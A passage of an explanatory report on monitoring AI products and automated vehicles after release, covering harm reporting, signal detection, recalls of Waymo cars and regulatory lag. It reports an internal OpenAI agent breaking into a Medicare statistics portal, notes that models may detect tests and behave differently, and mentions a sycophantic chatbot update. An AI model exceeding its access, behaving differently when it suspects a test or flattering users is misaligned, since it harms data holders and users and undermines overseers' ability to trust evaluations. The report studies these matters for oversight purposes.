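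More realistic tests would help, as they did with diesel cars. A certifier could also compare test results with a sample of real conversations, as the EU compares official fuel figures with readings from fuel meters in cars. Conversations are harder to collect than fuel and distance readings because they may contain very private information. Without such a comparison, a failed test is still good evidence against a model, but a pass deserves less confidence if the model probably detected signs that it was being tested.

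## How harm is noticed after release

Regulators rarely see a sample of real conversations, so they learn how a chatbot behaves in use mostly from reports of harm. They notice a harm this way only if someone connects it to the product and reports it, the regulator files the report under the right heading, and an analyst sees that it belongs to a pattern.

Some cases drop out at each step. Suppose a product harms 1,000 people. If 30% of them suspect the product, 10% of those report it, and the authority files 80% of the reports correctly, the authority ends up with 24 usable reports. If a television programme then doubles the share who suspect the product, the number of usable reports rises to 48, although the product is no more dangerous.

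Under-reporting is severe even where professionals know what to look for. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found that, in the median study, 94% went unreported.

### Where cases get lost

Harm from an AI product can go unreported because the people affected don't suspect the product, whereas a person hit by a car knows that a car was involved. A parent whose child has stopped sleeping may not know that the child talks to a chatbot at night, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software sorted the applications.

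The maker may not hear of the harm either. In February and March 2024, two Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The cars were using a "Level 2" system, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, found that the cars did not send Ford direct signs of a crash, such as an air bag deployment. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second after a month, when investigators called. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that the federal database of Level 2 crashes is probably incomplete.

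Ford had a legal duty to report such crashes, but only once it received "notice" of them. NHTSA defines notice broadly enough to include unverified complaints and news stories, but a company that collects little crash data still receives little notice. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with good data links may report more crashes than one without them because it hears of more. Its cars can therefore look more dangerous than those of a company that collects less data.

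Consumer Reports wants any maker that has the technology to monitor its cars to be required to identify and report crashes. NTSB recommends that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify the maker of reportable crashes automatically. Carmakers want NHTSA to drop Level 2 reporting altogether. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), says that companies must check every crash they hear about, and that they submitted an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year to NHTSA under another programme from 2018 to 2022. This is a real burden, but automatic notices could reduce it, especially if they included whether the Level 2 system was on. NTSB's proposal would also remove the advantage makers have when they don't know about crashes.

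Reports that do arrive can end up in the wrong category. NHTSA found that companies filing reports had sometimes confused Level 2 systems with automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions. Chatbot complaints are harder to sort. A complaint that a teenager has become attached to a chatbot and stopped seeing friends could go under mental health, child safety or offensive content, so an analyst who searches only one category will miss similar complaints filed under the others.

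### Three reporting duties

The table compares the duties for automated driving, medical devices and high-risk AI systems.

| Duty | Who reports | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order, as amended in 2025 | Manufacturers and operators named in the order, 106 as of May 2026 | A crash on a public road with the system on at some point in the last 30 seconds, if it causes a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag deployment, or if the car hits someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, also a tow-away or certain property damage | Five days after notice; for crashes with only property damage, the 15th of the next month |
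| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and importers, as well as hospitals and similar facilities | Information suggesting that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions likely to do so if they recur | 30 days for manufacturers and importers, but five working days for manufacturers in urgent cases; ten working days for hospitals |
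| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Article 72 requires continuous monitoring. Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | At most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident; ten for a death; two for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

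The reporting triggers require different judgements about cause. A carmaker only has to establish that the driving system was on and that, for example, an air bag deployed. A device maker must report if the device may have contributed to the harm. Under the AI Act, an event is a serious incident only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to it. If a user died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, that link would be the point in dispute, and a company that doubted it would have a reason not to report. A chatbot rule modelled on NHTSA's approach might require companies to report any death or hospital admission that a relative or doctor blames on the product.

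The 2025 amendment to NHTSA's order removed a one-day reporting deadline and set a $1,000 threshold for reporting some minor crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the amended order unchanged for now, and asked the White House budget office to approve it for another three years. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the added work. It also declined to require companies to report how far their fleets drive; it describes the order as an early-warning system and can ask for mileage when it investigates. Without mileage, the public cannot tell whether a company has many crashes because its cars are dangerous or because it has many cars on the road.

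The amended text of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the most likely reading is that they have no practical effect until the postponed rules start, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system.

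Most chatbots will remain outside these duties even then. The AI Act separately requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025. It can cover the companies that make the models behind the largest chatbots, but not a small firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model. The US Congress has not passed a comparable reporting law for chatbots.

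### Finding a pattern in the reports

Drug regulators have long searched their databases for products that attract an unusual share of reports about one kind of harm. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose an authority has 1,000 reports on one chatbot, of which 40 concern self-harm, and 10,000 reports on all other products, of which 100 do. For the chatbot, the odds that a report concerns self-harm are 40 to 960. For the other products, they are 100 to 9,900. The ratio of the two is

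(40 × 9,900) ÷ (960 × 100) ≈ 4.1

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 6.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Analysts often call a result a signal, meaning a reason to investigate, when there are at least three cases and the lower end of the interval is above 1.

The ratio does not establish a cause, because it compares reports with other reports and does not directly measure how many users came to harm. For example, people who already think about self-harm may be more likely to choose a chatbot that offers comfort. That chatbot would then have more reports of self-harm even if it made nobody worse.

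Accounting for the number of users can reverse the comparison. Suppose the chatbot has 100 million users and all the other products together have 50 million. The chatbot then has 0.4 self-harm reports per million users and the others have 2 per million, so its rate is a fifth of theirs even though its reporting odds ratio is 4.1. Even these rates would be misleading if users of one product were more likely to report harm than users of another.

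Publicity changes who reports, which can raise the ratio without any new harm. If a widely covered lawsuit prompts 40 more people to report old cases of self-harm involving the chatbot, the ratio rises to about 8.3. Unrelated complaints can lower the ratio and hide a signal. A billing error that produces 1,000 extra reports about the chatbot would cut the original ratio from 4.1 to 2.0.

The ratio also depends on which products are compared. If every chatbot encourages self-harm equally often and the database contains only chatbots, the ratio for each will be close to 1. This method is good at finding the worst product in a group, but it can miss a harm that the whole industry causes. To find that kind of harm, the authority needs figures for people who don't use chatbots, or a comparison over time.

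### What public incidents reveal about monitoring

Reporting duties depend on companies watching their own products. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for evidence of such monitoring using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures built largely from news reports. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 out of 1,365 records, leaving out deliberate misuse, scams, misinformation and copyright disputes. They then checked each incident against rules in the AI Act, European data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk, using automated keyword searches and the database's own labels.

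The operator's monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes in 77.1% of incidents. They also found no evidence of a report to an authority in 82.9% of the incidents to which they considered Article 73 applicable. Operators eventually recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents, though mostly after harm had occurred and outsiders had put pressure on them.

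These figures cannot show how many companies broke the law. The AI Act's high-risk rules had not taken effect, many of the incidents happened outside Europe, and many of the systems would not count as high-risk. The keyword searches may also have missed monitoring plans that existed, because a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to ask about the software company's plan or mention it.

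The sample also favours failures that outsiders discovered, because a fault that a company finds and repairs quickly will probably never appear in the news. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which means the 5% likely understates how often companies find their own faults. Even so, it is troubling that operators so rarely discovered the failures that were serious enough to become public.

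When the operator had detected the incident itself, 87.5% of cases fully or partly met the Article 72 criteria, compared with 5.3% of other cases. Mumtaz and colleagues treat this as a sign that internal monitoring may improve compliance, but warn that well-run companies may simply do both. The difference also partly reflects their criteria for Article 72, which included how the incident was detected, so a case detected by internal monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring.

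### The Medicare breach and the cost of waiting

A company that discovers an incident may still be slow to tell anyone. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so this was not a failure of a released product. The case is useful because the delay in disclosing it can be broken into stages, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

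| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
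| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. It then waited at least 29 days before emailing the Australian government, at an address for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, but the government could not check that until it knew about the breach.

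According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Wanting to get the facts right is reasonable, since a false alarm wastes an agency's time. But the portal stayed vulnerable while OpenAI investigated, and others could have found the same weakness.

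NHTSA's order deals with this conflict by requiring an early report, even an unverified one, followed by updates. The agency rejected proposals to require verification first because verification would delay important information. A deadline would also have helped in Australia. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of recording the breach, the government would have known by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, because it would have started only when the company became aware of the incident. To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to search their records regularly.

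### What companies can see in their own logs

Chatbot companies have information that regulators lack. Their logs can show how many people used a product, which version they had, how long they talked and what the chatbot told them. If a company also compares signs of distress between the groups in its A/B tests, it can find out whether an update caused a change in those signs, which a reporting odds ratio cannot show.

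In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning, and 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people at the time, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people may belong to more than one group.

Such estimates are sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI cautioned. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The company would estimate a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%. It can correct for this by having experts review a sample of conversations, including some that the detector did not flag, but experts often disagree about whether a conversation shows these signs.

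The logs also end with the conversation. They may record that a user described a plan for suicide, but not whether the user was later hospitalised. Hospitals and coroners know the outcome but usually not the conversation. Linking chat logs to hospital and coroners' records would be the most direct way to find out whether crises are more common after heavy chatbot use. It would also combine some of the most private information about a person, so researchers should do it only with volunteers and under strict controls. Volunteers may differ from other users, and finding more crises after heavy use would not prove that chatbots caused them.

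Otherwise, outsiders see only what a company chooses to publish or what an authority forces it to disclose. OpenAI published its estimates although no law required it to. The Federal Trade Commission can demand information and courts can order disclosure in a lawsuit, but this usually happens after harm has attracted attention. From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots will go a little further by requiring operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The number will be hard to interpret, because it can rise when more users are in distress or when the chatbot gets better at recognising distress.

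Regulators could learn much more without reading anyone's conversations. For each major version, a company could report the number of users, the time they spent and the share who showed signs of crisis, using the same definitions each time. An independent auditor would need to test the system that detects those signs on a sample of conversations, since a company could otherwise lower its figures by making the system less sensitive. The user numbers alone would help regulators, who could then calculate complaints per user instead of only counting complaints.

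## From a harm report to a recall or a software fix

Reports of harm make a product safer only if its maker acts on them or an authority can force it to. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has a settled procedure for this for cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has been through it several times. There is no equivalent procedure for general chatbots.

### How NHTSA investigates a defect

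NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation screens complaints, crash reports and news stories. If it finds signs of a possible safety defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it mainly asks the manufacturer for records of similar incidents. It then closes the case or begins an engineering analysis, where it can run its own tests and study the cause more closely.

The manufacturer can announce a recall at any point, and most do so without an order. If it refuses, NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, which the manufacturer can contest in court. After a recall, the agency can open a "recall query" to check whether the remedy was adequate.

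These investigations are slow. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general examined a sample of them from 2018 and 2019. Preliminary evaluations stayed open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days against a target of one year, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes*. A case that took the average time at both stages would last about 4.4 years. Staff blamed limited resources, a surge in correspondence and layers of approval.

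NHTSA's deputy head, Sophie Shulman, replied that missing an internal deadline does not make the agency's interventions inadequate, because the agency presses manufacturers to fix defects while an investigation is still open. This is a fair point, and Waymo fixed its software within weeks of the school bus investigation opening. But NHTSA then took almost a year to open a formal inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

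### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why the company's cars could stop for a school bus and then drive past the stop arm. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. It caused no known problem around school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' movements. After that, the software could wrongly register a stopped Waymo car as blocking the school bus, and the car would drive on.

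Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October based on one media report about that incident. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had very likely been others (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

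Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The fix reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and the last of them received it 56 days after the first known case.

NHTSA was still establishing the facts on 24 November, when the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had fixed the software and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. NHTSA followed with a formal request for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), on 3 December.

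Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Every car already had the new software, so the recall led to no further repairs, but it put a description of the fault and the remedy on the public record. NHTSA could later check the cars against that description.

Waymo said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the company said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations and was again asking Waymo to stop operating at those times.

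One of the January cases had a different cause. A Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as did five other vehicles, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Because remote workers are part of the system too, Waymo could have completely repaired the original fault and still have had cars passing school buses.

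On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query replaced the preliminary evaluation, which had lasted about 385 days.

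Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first case that Waymo's own monitoring found.

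NHTSA's statement is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the two months before the fix and 18 in the 12 months after it. Most (60%) would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 6 to 1.5. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. The later incidents show that the update did not end the problem, but the update may have reduced it considerably.

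### The freeway recalls and California's ban

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo took its cars off freeways, decided on a recall, and started sending out new software on 16 June. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

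The new software did not solve the problem. Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and on 9 November three of its cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101. A day later, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents.

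California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's operating permit in the state, banned the cars from freeways on 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had continued despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country.

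Within days of the ban becoming public, Waymo also announced two recalls of 4,488 vehicles each. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected in software before it filed the recall.

The number of vehicles differs from one action to the next, mainly because each covers a different part of a growing fleet.

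| Date | Action | Vehicles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | School bus evaluation | 2,000 (estimate) | Cars with the fifth-generation driving system |
| December 2025 | School bus recall | 3,067 | Fifth-generation cars that had the faulty software |
| Spring 2026 | Recall over flooded roads | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars |
| June 2026 | Construction zone recall | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to use freeways without a driver |
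| 6 November 2026 | School bus recall query | 2,895 | Fifth-generation cars |
| November 2026 | Recalls over closed lanes and police signals | 4,488 each | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet |

The query covers 172 fewer cars than the school bus recall it examines, probably because Waymo had since retired some of the older cars.

### Recalls and permit restrictions compared

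California restricted the permit two days after the incident on Highway 101. It could act this fast because restricting a permit does not require finding the cause of a fault. Keeping the cars off freeways protects road workers whether the fault lies in the cameras, the maps or the planning software.

A recall can also limit where a car may drive. After Waymo's cars drove into floodwater, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA. But in a voluntary recall, the company normally chooses the remedy and decides when it is ready. Waymo lifted its own freeway restriction in June, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and the state must agree that it has.

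A recall applies nationwide, whereas California's order applies only within the state. Waymo voluntarily paused freeway service elsewhere. The pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the three areas outside California where the company had offered such trips, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Restrictions can do harm too. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and some passengers who can no longer take a Waymo on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead. If the claim holds on freeways, a long ban could cause more crashes than it prevents. But a general crash rate is weak evidence about the risk in closed lanes, where the people in danger are on foot and did not choose that risk. California also limited the ban to freeways, which reduced the potential harm.

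Permits give a regulator this power only if a legislature has required them. A general chatbot has no operating permit for a regulator to restrict.

### What changes when the remedy is software

In an ordinary car recall, owners have to take their cars to a garage, and many never do. Waymo's school bus update reached about 3,000 cars in 12 days without anyone visiting a garage. A chatbot company can replace the model on its servers even faster.

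Speed of installation says nothing about whether the remedy works. A garage that replaces a cracked part can see that the new one is sound, but a software fix may work in the situations the engineers tested and fail in others. Someone has to keep counting incidents afterwards, and the Waymo figures show how long that might take. Its cars received 12 citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.65 a week. If the update had changed nothing and citations had kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the following two weeks would have been

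e^(−1.65 × 2) ≈ 4%

Two weeks without a citation would therefore have been good evidence that the update had helped. To show that it had removed at least 90% of the problem, Waymo would need about 18 weeks without a citation, because a tenth of the old rate is 0.165 citations a week and the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.165. The wait would be longer if it included school holidays and shorter if the fleet grew. An authority could set such a period in advance and treat the recall as provisional until it ended.

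An update can also create a fault. Waymo's school bus problem began when an update to another part of the software made a previously harmless feature dangerous. Going back to an older version is not always safe either, as OpenAI found when it replaced its sycophantic GPT-4o update with an earlier version that was also sycophantic. Companies can limit the damage by releasing an update to a few users or vehicles first, but a fault that appears once in a million miles will probably not show up in such a small group.

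A company can correct software without telling anyone. Car makers must report safety defects to NHTSA even when they have already fixed them, so the public knows how Waymo's fault arose, and rival companies can check their own cars for the same mistake. A chatbot company usually has no duty to report a dangerous answer it has corrected, so its competitors may repeat the error.

### AI medical devices

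The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the word "recall" for corrections as well as removals, so a recalled device may stay in the hospital and receive new software. Lee and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) found that recalls of AI medical devices tended to come soon after FDA clearance and mostly affected devices without reported clinical validation. Diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common cause.

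Makers can get most such devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. If hospitals are then the first to test a device thoroughly, one would expect early recalls. But some of this pattern is inevitable because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared 18 months ago cannot yet have been recalled in its third year. To tell whether AI devices really fail early, researchers would have to compare them with other devices of the same age.

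Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA handle frequent updates by approving a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes what the maker may alter, how it will test each change and what results it must get. The maker can then release updates within the plan without a new application. This suits routine retraining, because the FDA reviews the method once instead of every version, but it does not help with changes that nobody foresaw.

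### When an update makes a new product

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's main safety requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The rule will matter in practice once the postponed high-risk requirements begin to apply.

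It can be hard to tell when a change is substantial. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it on new data every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness to older patients, and changes how the software explains its decisions. Hospital engineers also make changes. The provider insists it is the same system because its accuracy stays stable, but many clinicians find the explanations useless and want a full reassessment.

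Ferrario proposes that an updated system is still the same one if it has the same function, has to meet the same requirements (such as accuracy, fairness and explanations) and meets them to the same degree. The hospital's software would probably fail this test even though its accuracy had not changed. An advantage of the proposal is that providers would have to write down what they promise, so an inspector could check whether it still holds. Taken literally, though, the proposal would also count a system as new if it had only become safer, and a provider facing an expensive reassessment might put off the improvement. A legal rule would therefore need to treat improvements more leniently than declines.

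Small changes can also add up. If each update lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and the provider treats any drop under 0.5 points as minor, ten updates will lower accuracy by three points without prompting a review. Providers should therefore compare each new version with the one that passed the assessment, not just with the previous one.

Ferrario also points out that the Act has no clear test for whether two versions in use at the same time count as one system. This matters for companies that run A/B tests, because an assessment of one variant may provide little information about another.

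The EU AI Act does not treat compliance as proof of safety, and neither does American law on car defects. Under Article 82 of the Act, if a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, a national authority must require the company to remove the risk. The European Commission then reviews whether the measure was justified. Article 82 does not cover ordinary chatbots, because they are not high-risk systems.

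### Who could order a chatbot off the market

No American agency can order a company to withdraw a general chatbot solely because it is unsafe. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest. It can ask a court for an injunction or bring its own case, but it has to show that the company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A company could argue that hundreds of millions of people find its chatbot useful.

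The FTC has stopped some uses of AI. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security, after the FTC alleged that the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. State attorneys general can also ask a court to stop a company from offering a harmful chatbot to their residents. If a company fought the FTC or a state, withdrawing its product would probably require a judge's decision and could take months or years. The FDA could act faster against a chatbot marketed for diagnosis or treatment, because selling a medical device without the required clearance is already illegal.

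National regulators in Europe have more direct powers and can order an AI system off the market if it presents a risk and breaks the AI Act. For an ordinary chatbot, the most relevant rule would be the ban on harmful manipulation. The regulator would have to show that the chatbot used manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distorted people's behaviour, and that this caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Evidence that a chatbot flatters its users would not be enough.

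Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall the general-purpose models behind chatbots. It can do so to enforce the AI Act's duties or to address a serious systemic risk. A companion app with a few thousand users would be very unlikely to pose such a risk, even if it seriously harmed some of them.

The quickest withdrawal so far came under data protection law. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there the next day and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The law let the authority impose a temporary limit before it had finished investigating, much as California did with Waymo's permit. But the authority could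 act only on breaches of privacy law, so it could not have used this power against a chatbot that handled personal data lawfully but encouraged a user to self-harm.

All these powers work best when the chatbot runs on the company's own servers. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model after an authority orders its withdrawal.

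## How long rules take to follow harm

An authority that already has a suitable power can act within days, as California did when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026. If it needs a new rule, the wait is usually much longer. Regulatory lag, the time between a product's first harm and the date when a rule against that harm takes effect in practice, has up to six parts:

1. People are harmed before anyone connects the harm to the product.
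2. An agency or legislature knows about the harm but has not decided to make a rule.
3. Officials gather evidence, draft the rule and consult on it.
4. Opponents challenge the rule in court.
5. Companies get a grace period before they must comply.
6. Products sold before the rule remain in use until they wear out.

A court can also send an agency back to an earlier stage. The 2016 judgment against the magnet rule left the United States without a standard for magnet sets for almost six years.

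### Counting late rules

Congress often orders the road safety agency, NHTSA, to write a particular rule by a fixed date, which makes lateness easy to measure. *Traffic Safety* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, examined 22 rules that Congress had ordered in 2012 and 2015. By 11 April 2022, NHTSA had finished six of them, proposed another seven, begun work on six and not started three. The finished rules that had deadlines were between about five months and nearly six years late.

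NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* shows that the agency had completed 38 of 57 mandates by December 2024. Eleven of the 57 came from a law passed in 2021. The other 46 came from the 2012 and 2015 laws, and the agency had completed 34 of those, or 74%, compared with 27% in GAO's count.

Part of this improvement is real, since NHTSA issued 37 final rules in three years. But the two counts use different lists. GAO left out rules that involved only minor changes or no substantive policy decision, so its list for the same two laws is less than half as long. Completing a mandate also does not always produce a standard. NHTSA completed its mandate on seat back safety by publishing an advance notice in July 2024, which was all the law required. NHTSA is supposed to update Congress twice a year, but according to GAO, it had not issued its next report by 21 January 2026.

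*Held Back* (Gosselar, 2008), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, listed seven unfinished Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rules on hazards such as flammable furniture and baby bath seats. CPSC had been considering them for an average of 9.6 years. That figure reflects an older procedure, which required CPSC to publish an advance notice before every proposal. This step is now optional.

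The average is also a poor guide to how long a typical rule took, because a list of unfinished rules overrepresents slow ones. Suppose an agency starts two rules every year, one that takes a year and one that takes ten. The average rule takes 5.5 years, but on any given day the agency has one quick rule and ten slow ones in progress, and those 11 take an average of 9.2 years. Gosselar's list also left out rules begun after 2004. On the other hand, the seven rules were unfinished, so they would end up taking longer than the ages Gosselar recorded.

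All these counts include only hazards that an agency or Congress had decided to address, so they miss harms that nobody has noticed and harms that officials have chosen to leave alone.

### Dressers that tip over

A small child who climbs on the open drawers of a dresser can pull it over. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022) counts 199 reported deaths of children since 2000, and 11 of adults under 65. These are minimum figures because CPSC does not hear of every case.

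CPSC tried other measures before it wrote a rule. Forty-three recalls between 2000 and mid-2022 covered 21.5 million dressers and similar units. In June 2015 CPSC launched a campaign urging parents to anchor furniture to the wall, and in 2016 its staff reviewed the voluntary standards.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published an advance notice on 30 November 2017, a proposal on 3 February 2022 and a final rule on 25 November 2022. The law normally allows 12 months between the notice and the proposal, and 60 days between the proposal and the final rule. These steps took 50 months and almost ten months respectively. The rule was due to take effect in May 2023, but in December 2022 Congress told CPSC to adopt a suitable voluntary standard instead. A revised industry standard became mandatory on 1 September 2023.

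The standard covers only new dressers. CPSC estimates that a dresser lasts 15 years on average. It also estimates that Americans had about 230 million dressers in use in 2021 and bought 20.6 million that year. At that rate, it would take about 11 years to sell as many compliant dressers as were in use in 2021. Some of the old ones will stay in use for decades longer than the average.

### Rear seat-belt reminders

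Two safety groups petitioned NHTSA in 2007 to require rear seat-belt reminders, which warn the driver with a light or sound when a passenger is not wearing a belt. Congress ordered a rule in July 2012. NHTSA published an advance notice in September 2019, a proposal in September 2023 and the final rule in January 2025, twelve and a half years after the order. As first published, the rule gave manufacturers until September 2027 to comply for rear seats.

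NHTSA told Congress that it missed the deadline because it needed more time to consider comments on the proposal and complete the rule. This may explain the 16 months after the proposal, but it cannot explain the seven years before the advance notice.

Even in 2027, only new cars will have to comply, so the reminders will probably spread as slowly as electronic stability control did.

### A ban in eleven months

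The EU's newest ban on an AI product followed a scandal much faster. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, and within days people were using it to make realistic sexual images of women and girls without their consent. The nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that users made at least 6,700 such images between 5 and 6 January alone, according to TNW's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

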